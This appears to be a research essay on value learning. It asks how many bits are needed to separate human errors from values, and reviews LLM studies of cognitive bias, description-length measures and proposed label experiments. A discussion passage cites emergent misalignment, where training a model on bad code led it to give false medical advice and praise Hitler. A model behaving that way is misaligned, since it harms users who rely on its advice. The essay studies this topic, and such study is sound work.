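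This resembles the failure in the pessimistic scenario, in which a system learns a category that matches the human one in obvious cases but differs from it elsewhere. But the models had only one-line definitions, while the annotators had the full codebook and two rounds of practice. If giving the models the codebook closed the gap, its length would have to be added to the 2,500 bits. The human standard is also imprecise, since the annotators often disagreed and one of the paper's authors settled the final labels.

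Language models can also copy human mistakes about what counts as a mistake. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, adapted a study in which people learned that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The participants estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then updated their estimates after learning that one had performed surgery. Their answers came close to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining earlier expectations with new evidence. But they condemned a person who used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that a man was more likely than a woman to be the surgeon, and often called that person sexist.

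GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two older models, showed the same inconsistency more strongly than people did. A system that used their verdicts as error labels would mark some sound reasoning as wrong. Someone might still have moral objections to saying such things, so the judge's instructions should specify whether to assess if a belief is accurate or if it is decent to express it.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) test Armstrong's suggestion about psychology research more directly. They gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, the abstracts of papers about loss aversion, then asked them to accept or reject gambles. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as much as gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after an abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 after one reporting almost none. Qwen's weights moved in the same direction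 but by much less.

The models copied loss aversion even though the papers described it as a bias. However, the instructions told them to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have tried to answer as the people in the paper would. The experiment also tested the models' choices, not their ability to identify human mistakes, and a system can recognise an error and still imitate it. But anyone who uses Armstrong's 640-bit instruction would have to add that the system should learn about the biases without adopting them.

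The papers' findings also conflict, and "take it as roughly true" isn't enough to determine which to believe. One paper estimates that losses weigh 1.96 times as much as gains on average. Another reanalyses the same data and gets 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size.

In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about two currencies of exactly equal value. They said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who likes money would choose the larger amount, so these choices don't show a liking for Tenits. GPT-4o inferred that people liked Tenits more every time. The prompt's wording may have encouraged this, because the researchers also told the models that people tended to treat the two currencies differently. Still, a value learner has to avoid this kind of mistake.

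### Predicting choices and explaining them

A language model that can't predict people's errors is unlikely to be a good guide to them, and greater ability at other tasks doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studies a game in which each player picks a number and tries to be closest to a fixed fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly, they would all pick zero, but people usually stop after a few steps of reasoning and pick something higher. According to Teo, recent studies find that more capable models move towards the perfect answer and away from how people play.

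*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes an explanation in which a human decision is the classically rational choice plus a correction, and language models compute only the rational part. If the correction consisted entirely of errors, a language model would already separate them from values. But if the rational part is selfish, the correction for a generous person includes her kindness as well as her mistakes. A selfish rational part would also make the explanation inconsistent with the paper's report that models divide money more fairly than people do in games where a purely selfish player would keep as much as possible.

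In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (January 2026) had 1,648 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. The wording of the options and presenting one option as the existing arrangement both affected people's choices, and some of these effects grew when the conversation was more demanding. Given the conversation and some facts about the person, language models reproduced these patterns, though their accuracy varied between problems. GPT-4 models did better than the newer GPT-5.

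Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. A value learner should do roughly the same if people's preferences are mostly values and their false beliefs are errors. The match could be accidental, because questions about beliefs tend to have correct answers that developers can train for, while questions about preferences don't. Humanlike preferences can also include biases.

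An earlier study shows that a model can match human judgement and still mispredict what people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict choices between the gambles that Peterson and colleagues had collected. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's real choices when it was asked what monkeys would choose than when it was asked about people.

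The models also judged how strongly a person's choice suggests a preference, for example how strongly taking one sweet and leaving a bag of two others suggests that the person likes the sweet they took. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to what one would infer if the chooser were perfectly rational. People also seem to assume that others are more rational than they really are.

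Armstrong's optimistic scenario includes the hope that a system could copy the part of the human mind that interprets other people. GPT-4o apparently did this for choices between sweets. But the intended decomposition must fit considered human judgement, and a model that quickly guesses that people intend what they do would mistake many errors for values. It might need further instructions to go beyond that first guess. Centaur's results show that training can also improve the predictions.

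### Few bits, given the model

All these experiments start with a trained language model, so in the earlier notation they concern K(p,R | π\*, z), where z is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Horter's judge for CogBias has about 7 billion weights, or 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 50 bits for the calibration. A researcher who thinks a usable error model must be about as complex as a model of human cognition could reply that the judge is already a complex model of people and the 50 bits only adjust it.

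Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture applies to programming languages in which only a few basic operations have short descriptions. A trained language model is in effect a language in which "bias" also has a short description, because the weights supply much of what the word means. Success with few labels therefore doesn't contradict the conjecture or show that few bits would be enough to separate errors from values without the model.

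But the size of the weights doesn't show that many extra bits are needed without the model, either. A developer produces the weights by running a training program on a large collection of text. If the program, including any fixed starting values, is 100,000 characters long, anyone with the text needs only another 800,000 bits to reproduce the weights. People wrote most of the text, and writing is behaviour, so someone who had all the writers' complete policies and knew the situations in which they wrote could reproduce that writing too. Most of the 112 billion bits may therefore describe what people do, which the definition of extra bits takes as given. One person's policy contains much less of this information, because it includes only what that person would write.

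Developers often add human judgements later in training. GPT-4o learned from people's ratings of answers, and Claude from a written set of principles. A million comparisons between two answers could contain up to a million bits, some of them about what counts as a mistake. Counting only the labels in a new experiment leaves out this earlier information.

Language models weaken the circularity objection. A language model can learn how people use the word "preference" without being given a definition. By training on text, it can learn to predict that a psychologist would call a certain choice a bias. That prediction is still knowledge about behaviour, and it is compatible with the view that every psychologist is a perfectly rational author with odd tastes. Treating the prediction as an error label is a normative assumption, but one that can be stated in a sentence.

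### Ten dimensions or a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 online post, argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution made human motivation depend on a few underlying quantities. A small genetic change could then alter behaviour without redesigning the whole brain. The post argues that a machine might be able to learn ten such quantities from examples, but probably not a thousand.

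The calculation uses a formula from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The paper treats an expert's reward as a weighted sum of k known features, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. It suffices to watch

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ is the expert's discount factor. The post uses 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for δ. The last row of the table adds the number of bits needed to record the k feature weights at 7 bits each.

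| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, looking about 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Demonstrations, looking about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Bits to record the weights | 70 | 7,000 |

The post says that complex values need at least 20 billion samples and that a bottleneck cuts this number by a factor of about 200 (the exact ratio is 177). The arithmetic is about right, but the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum, so it can't show that 20 billion are necessary.

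The guarantee is also for performance roughly as good as the expert's, which Abbeel and Ng's method can achieve without finding the expert's true reward. A machine that met this standard by watching the chess player from the first section could repeat her mistake of losing the queen. The formula therefore gives no information about how to separate her errors from her values.

The number of samples can differ greatly from the number of bits. As with the parameters of choice models, a hundred times as many examples add only about 3.3 bits to each recorded number. In the bottom right of the table, the formula gives 21 billion as the number of demonstrations needed to find weights that fit in 7,000 bits. Conversely, one sample consisting of a sentence such as "ignore the random number" can replace thousands of observed bids for a machine that can interpret it. The extra bits are counted as if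 the whole policy were known, so they don't include the effort of collecting demonstrations.

The 7,000 bits leave out the definitions of the features, which could be much longer. This matters for an argument that one participant makes in the discussion under the post. The participant cites work on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to write bad code can also lead it to give false medical advice and support Hitler. Researchers often find that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this change. The participant takes this as evidence that a very small part of the model represents morality, and therefore that values have few dimensions.

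Another participant replies that such a direction only shows where something falls on a scale of goodness the model has already learned. A model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but sending an alien a single 16-bit number would not explain elephants, because the number is useful only to a reader who already has the concept.

The first participant accepts this and instead uses a model's weights to set an upper limit on the length of the concept. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains some decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned, so the approximation takes at most 64 billion bits, and probably far fewer. This limit is much too loose to show that goodness is simple, and we can't tell from it how much of the concept is a judgement about errors.

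Another objection is that even if evolution gave people simple reward circuits, what they come to value also depends on everything they experience. Two people with identical circuits could grow up to care about different things, and a description of the circuits alone wouldn't be enough to tell which person cared about what.

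## Experiments that could decide between the two sides

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test to estimate how many dimensions human values have. People compare pairs of options while researchers track how quickly a model learns to predict their answers. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should improve little after roughly 150 comparisons.

That result would show how compactly a model can describe people's answers, but not which answers are mistakes. Suppose two teams have perfect models of a man who buys a lottery ticket every week, but one team thinks he misjudges his chances and the other thinks he enjoys hoping. Their predictions are identical, so observing his purchases for another thousand weeks wouldn't show which team is right.

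If people who have thought about the case label the ticket a mistake, the team that blames misjudgement can move ahead, because it will have given that label a higher probability. Treating such labels as true is a normative assumption, and the experiment measures how much information a machine needs once someone has made that assumption.

### Adding up the bits

The main test starts with a system that already has a strong model of human behaviour. The experimenters give it a case describing what someone did and what the same person would do in related situations. The system outputs a probability that people would, on reflection, call the choice a mistake. The experimenters then reveal the label, and the system learns from it before the next case.

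As in any prequential code, a label takes more bits the lower the probability the system had assigned it. A label assigned a probability of 50 per cent takes 1 bit, and one assigned 10 per cent takes about 3.3 bits.

For each kind of bias, the experiment needs some cases where the behaviour is an error and some where it reflects the person's values. In the sunk-cost cases, for example, only some of the people who finish a dull course should be making a mistake. If all of them were, a single label could mark every sunk-cost case as an error, and the system would only have to recognise the topic.

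The experimenters introduce new kinds of bias in random order as the test proceeds. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, later kinds should add almost nothing beyond unavoidable noise, but in his pessimistic scenario each should need its own labels.

The numbers in this example are invented. The test covers 40 kinds of bias with 25 cases each, which makes 1,000 labels. Labellers disagree and make slips, so even the best possible system can't predict every label. This leaves a noise floor of 0.2 bits per label, or 200 bits for the whole test, which means that about 3 per cent of labels go against the best prediction.

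Suppose the first 50 labels, at 1 bit each, are enough to learn every kind. The other 950 labels take 0.2 bits each, or 190 bits, so the total is 240 bits, 40 more than the noise floor of 200. If instead each of the 40 kinds needs 10 labels of its own at 1 bit each, those 400 labels take 400 bits and the other 600 take 120. The total is then 520 bits and the excess is 320, or 8 bits per kind.

| Kinds of bias so far | Total if 50 labels unlock everything | Excess | Total if every kind needs 10 labels | Excess |
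|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 80 |
| 20 | 140 | 40 | 260 | 160 |
| 40 | 240 | 40 | 520 | 320 |

After five kinds the totals are identical, so a small study could easily miss the difference. The totals also leave out the learning program and the question the experimenters ask the system. A question of 60 characters takes 480 bits, twice the smaller total, but its length is fixed, so it doesn't affect how fast the excess grows.

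If the excess grew steadily by 8 bits per kind of error, that would count against a single short key, but it would only weakly support the view that a usable error model is about as complex as human cognition. The Cognitive Bias Codex lists 188 biases, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes this chart as the starting point for a dataset of 30. At 8 bits each, the excess for all 188 would be 1,504 bits, the length of a two-line email. It would become enormous only if people make far more kinds of error than psychologists have named, or if the cases within a kind have so little in common that each needs its own label.

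The experimenters would also have to decide what counts as a new kind. If ten of the 40 were variations on framing, the later ones would look easy. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* offers one guide. It studied anchoring, framing, the certainty effect and outcome bias, and found that people who were more prone to one were not similarly prone to another, which suggests that these biases have different causes. Even so, the four might not need different labels, because one rule might identify them all as errors.

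### Existing methods

Researchers already use code lengths to study what neural networks have learned, and these can reveal differences that final accuracy misses. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained small classifiers to read parts of speech from a language model's internal activity. As a control, they also trained classifiers on tags assigned to each word at random. At one layer of the model, accuracy was 96.3 per cent for the random tags and 93.7 per cent for the real ones. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the classifier needed more examples to learn arbitrary tags.

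With noisy labels, the total description length keeps growing even after a system has learned everything it can. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) therefore subtracts the noise floor and counts only the surplus, which is difficult because nobody knows the true floor.

The closest existing method to the label test comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They replace the unknown floor with something measurable, the average number of bits that the fully trained system needs for each new case:

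excess description length = bits to encode n labels in sequence − n × (final bits per new label).

This works well for measuring what a system has learned, but it could badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much there was to learn. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected excess for random labels is zero. If the system found no pattern in the error labels, every label would take 1 bit from beginning to end, the trained system would still need 1 bit per label, and the excess would be zero. That would look like the best possible result for the short-rule side, although it is actually the worst. With a human noise floor of 0.2 bits, the same result gives an excess of 800 bits.

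The floor should therefore come from people. Two labellers who each depart from the best prediction 3 per cent of the time, independently of each other, will disagree on about 6 per cent of cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a statistical model for dividing this variation between the case, the labeller and the circumstances. Some of the variation may be predictable, since a strict labeller is probably strict about most things.

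A small error in the floor could still produce a false result. If the true floor were 0.3 bits and the experimenters used 0.2, the excess would seem to grow by 2.5 bits per kind even if the first 50 labels had supplied a key that worked for every kind. The experimenters could check for this by comparing early and late labels within each new kind. The first 10 should take more bits than the last 10 if every kind needs 10 labels of its own, but about the same number if an earlier key already works, whatever the floor is.

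The number of labels is a poor substitute for the number of bits. Donoway and colleagues point out that one yes-or-no label can settle a choice among many rules. Suppose a system gives equal weight to 1,024 rules, and only one of them classifies a certain purchase as an error. An "error" label then takes 10 bits to encode and rules out every rule but the right one.

A low excess is also more informative than a high one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess of a sequential code over the trained network's own code for the same data is an upper bound on one measure of the network's description length. So if the excess is small, what the system learned from the labels has a short description, given what it knew at the start. A large excess might only mean that the system learns inefficiently. Running eight different learning programs and keeping the best one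 would reduce this problem, and specifying which one was kept adds only 3 bits.

Work on other abilities suggests that a short key is possible. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study that uses the same measure as Donoway and colleagues, found that bringing out an ability a language model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one, and sometimes only a few bits in a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the information by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which closed up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. But *Bits That Count* covers skills such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, where people rarely dispute the answers.

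### Labels the system has already seen

Horter and colleagues came closest to running the label test on human errors, and part of their study seems to favour a short key. On their smaller dataset, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer in 98 per cent of pairs without any calibration labels. If its stated confidence matched this accuracy, each label would take about 0.14 bits to encode, which is below even the invented noise floor.

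However, the dataset covers eight textbook biases, all of which may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers had also used a language model to choose the answer that best fitted each bias, so the judge may partly have been matching another model's choices. A model trained on this dataset answered 44.3 per cent of questions from CogBias correctly, compared with 37.7 per cent without that training. But the improvement was on new cases of a bias already in the dataset, because all of these questions were about anchoring.

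Rewriting the questions would remove only some of the problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes between models that have memorised a test question word for word and models whose memory of it is more diffuse. Paraphrasing a question defeats word-for-word memorisation, but only new material reveals the diffuse kind. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses a program to generate small worlds with fictional names, dates and relationships, so that a model can't rely as much on remembered facts. An error test could generate its cases this way, but a system that has read about anchoring will still recognise it when the names are invented.

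Whether that is cheating depends on what the experimenters want to measure. If they allow the machine a library of human writing, it can legitimately know about anchoring, as long as it hasn't seen the test's own labels. If they want to measure the extra bits needed without a library, they need a comparison. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measure how useful an aid is by encoding the same labels with and without it, averaging over five random runs. Experimenters could encode the error labels once with a language model and once with a model trained only on records of choices. The difference in code length would estimate how many bits the writing supplied. A strong choices-only model would be hard to build, since even Centaur started as a language model.

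Easy cues can also lower the total. *CogBias* (2026), a paper with the same name as the dataset, describes classifiers used to detect biases in the internal activity of two language models. They scored 100 per cent on all 30 types of bias and easily passed a check against shuffled labels. But they scored over 99 per cent even at the stage where a model has only looked up individual words. The paper concludes that the classifiers had detected the wording of the instructions instead of the biases. To prevent this, the test should pair each error with a sensible choice described in nearly the same words.

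### Agents with hidden errors

Experimenters could also run the test on many artificial agents built with known goals and errors. The learner would see everything the agents do but not their code, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues hide the reward from their observer. *From Weights to Words* (2026) used simulated participants with known tastes, noisy choices and a 10 per cent chance of a mistake in each piece of feedback.

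The experiment can use errors that no psychology book describes. For example, one agent might overvalue anything it finds on a prime-numbered turn, while another actually prefers things found then. If a short rule is enough to separate errors from values, a learner that has seen labels for the first few habits should need few labels for later ones. If errors have little in common, the thirtieth habit should take about as many bits as the first.

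The results could be misleading if programmers write every error as a bonus added to some object's value, because the learner then only has to discover that template and the excess will level off. To reduce this risk, several teams could write agents independently and limit the agents' memory and computing time, so that errors arise without anyone writing them in. Even then, the agents' errors might be easier to separate from their values than a person's are. A result in favour of short rules would therefore be less convincing than a result against them, because learners that can't separate errors from values in simple programs are unlikely to manage it in people.

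The same design can also check for leaks. The experimenters could use the proof from Biechy and colleagues to build 200 pairs of agents that behave alike, although only one agent in each pair misreads outcomes, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which agent to show first. The labels for the order must then take about 200 bits on average, however clever the learner is. If the learner needs far fewer, it has found an unintended clue, such as a file name.

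### Rules on paper

Experimenters could also ask each person who thinks a short rule is enough to submit one before anyone collects the cases, such as "A choice is a mistake if the person would gladly lose the tendency behind it." Labellers who haven't seen the rules would then judge the cases, and a language model would apply each rule to the same cases. A rule's score would be its length plus the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the rule.

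The test needs many cases. Listing 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes at most 1,000 bits, so a 500-character rule, which takes 4,000 bits, could not shorten the description. In the invented example, the rule saves at most 0.8 bits per label, so offsetting its length would take at least 5,000 cases. A language model can encode ordinary English at roughly 1 bit per character, which would reduce that minimum to about 625 cases.

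If the short-rule side is right, at least one of the submitted rules should work about as well on the fortieth kind of bias as on the first. The other side would expect every rule to need more exceptions for each new kind. Choosing the best rule after seeing the labels is a fairly small problem if the candidates are counted, because naming one of 1,024 rules takes only 10 bits.

A bigger problem is that the language model might ignore the rule and use its own judgement. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tested a method that turns people's choices between chatbot answers into a few written principles, which a language model then uses to predict other choices. To check whether the model followed the principles, they also reversed all the choices, so that its own opinions would usually be wrong. Without principles, the model agreed with 27 per cent of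 the reversed choices. With principles that GPT-4o had written from 65 examples, GPT-4o agreed with 66 per cent of unseen reversed choices, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance.

Experimenters could reverse the error labels and the rules in the same way. If a system predicts the original labels equally well with the submitted rule, the reversed rule and no rule, the submitted rule has not improved its predictions.

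### Other labellers and second thoughts

A key that works for one group's labels might fail for another's. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) found in *Folk standards of sound judgment* that people distinguish being rational, which they associate with getting what one prefers, from being reasonable, which also involves attention to other people and social norms. In experiments in North America and Pakistan, the two standards led people to different conclusions about sound judgement. The question put to labellers should therefore specify which standard to use. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* extends this research to Chinese participants because the distinction might be a product of European Enlightenment ideals.

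The experimenters could measure how much culture adds to the description length by having people in several countries label the same cases, then encoding each country's labels given the others'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries disagree on 100 of the 1,000 cases. If the disagreements are scattered at random, specifying them takes about 464 bits. If they make up all the cases in four of the 40 kinds, naming those four kinds takes about 17 bits. The short-rule side predicts something like the smaller number, and that it will stop growing as the test adds kinds. The other side predicts new disagreements in most kinds, with little pattern.

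Asking a language model how people in each country would answer would be cheaper than surveying them, but it would probably make the short-rule side look better than it should. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who rated 150 everyday situations. The estimated differences between societies were less than half the measured size. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Asking in local languages helped a little.

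The same people should also label the cases twice, before and after hearing arguments on both sides. The short-rule side would expect the later labels to be easier to encode, because one instruction, "use the later label", would work for every kind of bias. The other side would expect the changes to depend on the case, the person and perhaps the order of the arguments. The order needs care because people in the revision experiments switched towards whichever argument they had read. If everyone hears the same persuasive argument last, their labels will be easy to compress because that argument has influenced them all in the same way.

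### When labellers share a mistake

Labellers who make different mistakes cause relatively little trouble. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a language model can replace human labellers. In simulations where each labeller had a personal bias, the method passed the better model at least 98 per cent of the time and the worse one at most 2 per cent. But a model that repeats an error the labellers share will agree with them, which limits every test that uses human labels as its standard.

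In the label test, an error shared by the labellers could look like success. Suppose they call a decision a mistake whenever it turns out badly. The system would learn this short rule from a few cases and the excess would soon level off, but the rule would describe the labellers' outcome bias.

Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a reward model is likely to learn errors that consistently push in one direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains. Agreement between labellers is also weak evidence that a label is correct, because the labellers may share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and language models, therefore assigns a probability to each explanation of agreement, a correct label or a shared bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive.

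Experimenters can test for a bias they suspect. For example, they could show half of the labellers a decision with a good outcome and the other half the same decision with a bad outcome. If the two groups label the decision differently, the outcome has influenced their labels.

### Whether the labels are right

That check works only because the experimenters already believe that a decision's outcome shouldn't affect whether it was a mistake. Someone who disagreed would see the same difference between the groups and conclude that both had judged correctly.

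Psychologists who study memory rarely face this problem, because they can check a participant's answers against the list of words they presented. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* contrasts this with research on reasoning and decision-making, where experimenters need a theory of what people ought to do before they can call anything an error. Those theories mostly come from fields outside psychology, such as economics and mathematics.

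Even an agreed theory may not identify what the person really wanted. *Debiasing or regularisation?* examines a proposal to correct people's stated preferences on the assumption that expected utility theory is the right standard. A person's inconsistent choices can't all follow from one set of preferences that satisfies the theory. But many sets satisfy it, and the inconsistency doesn't show which one is the person's own.

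The number of bits can't settle this either. Suppose one group of labellers sides with Savage about the Allais gambles and another sides with Allais, and each applies its view consistently. Each set of labels could take 240 bits. Swapping "error" and "sensible" in all 1,000 labels would also leave the total unchanged for a system with no expectations about which is which.
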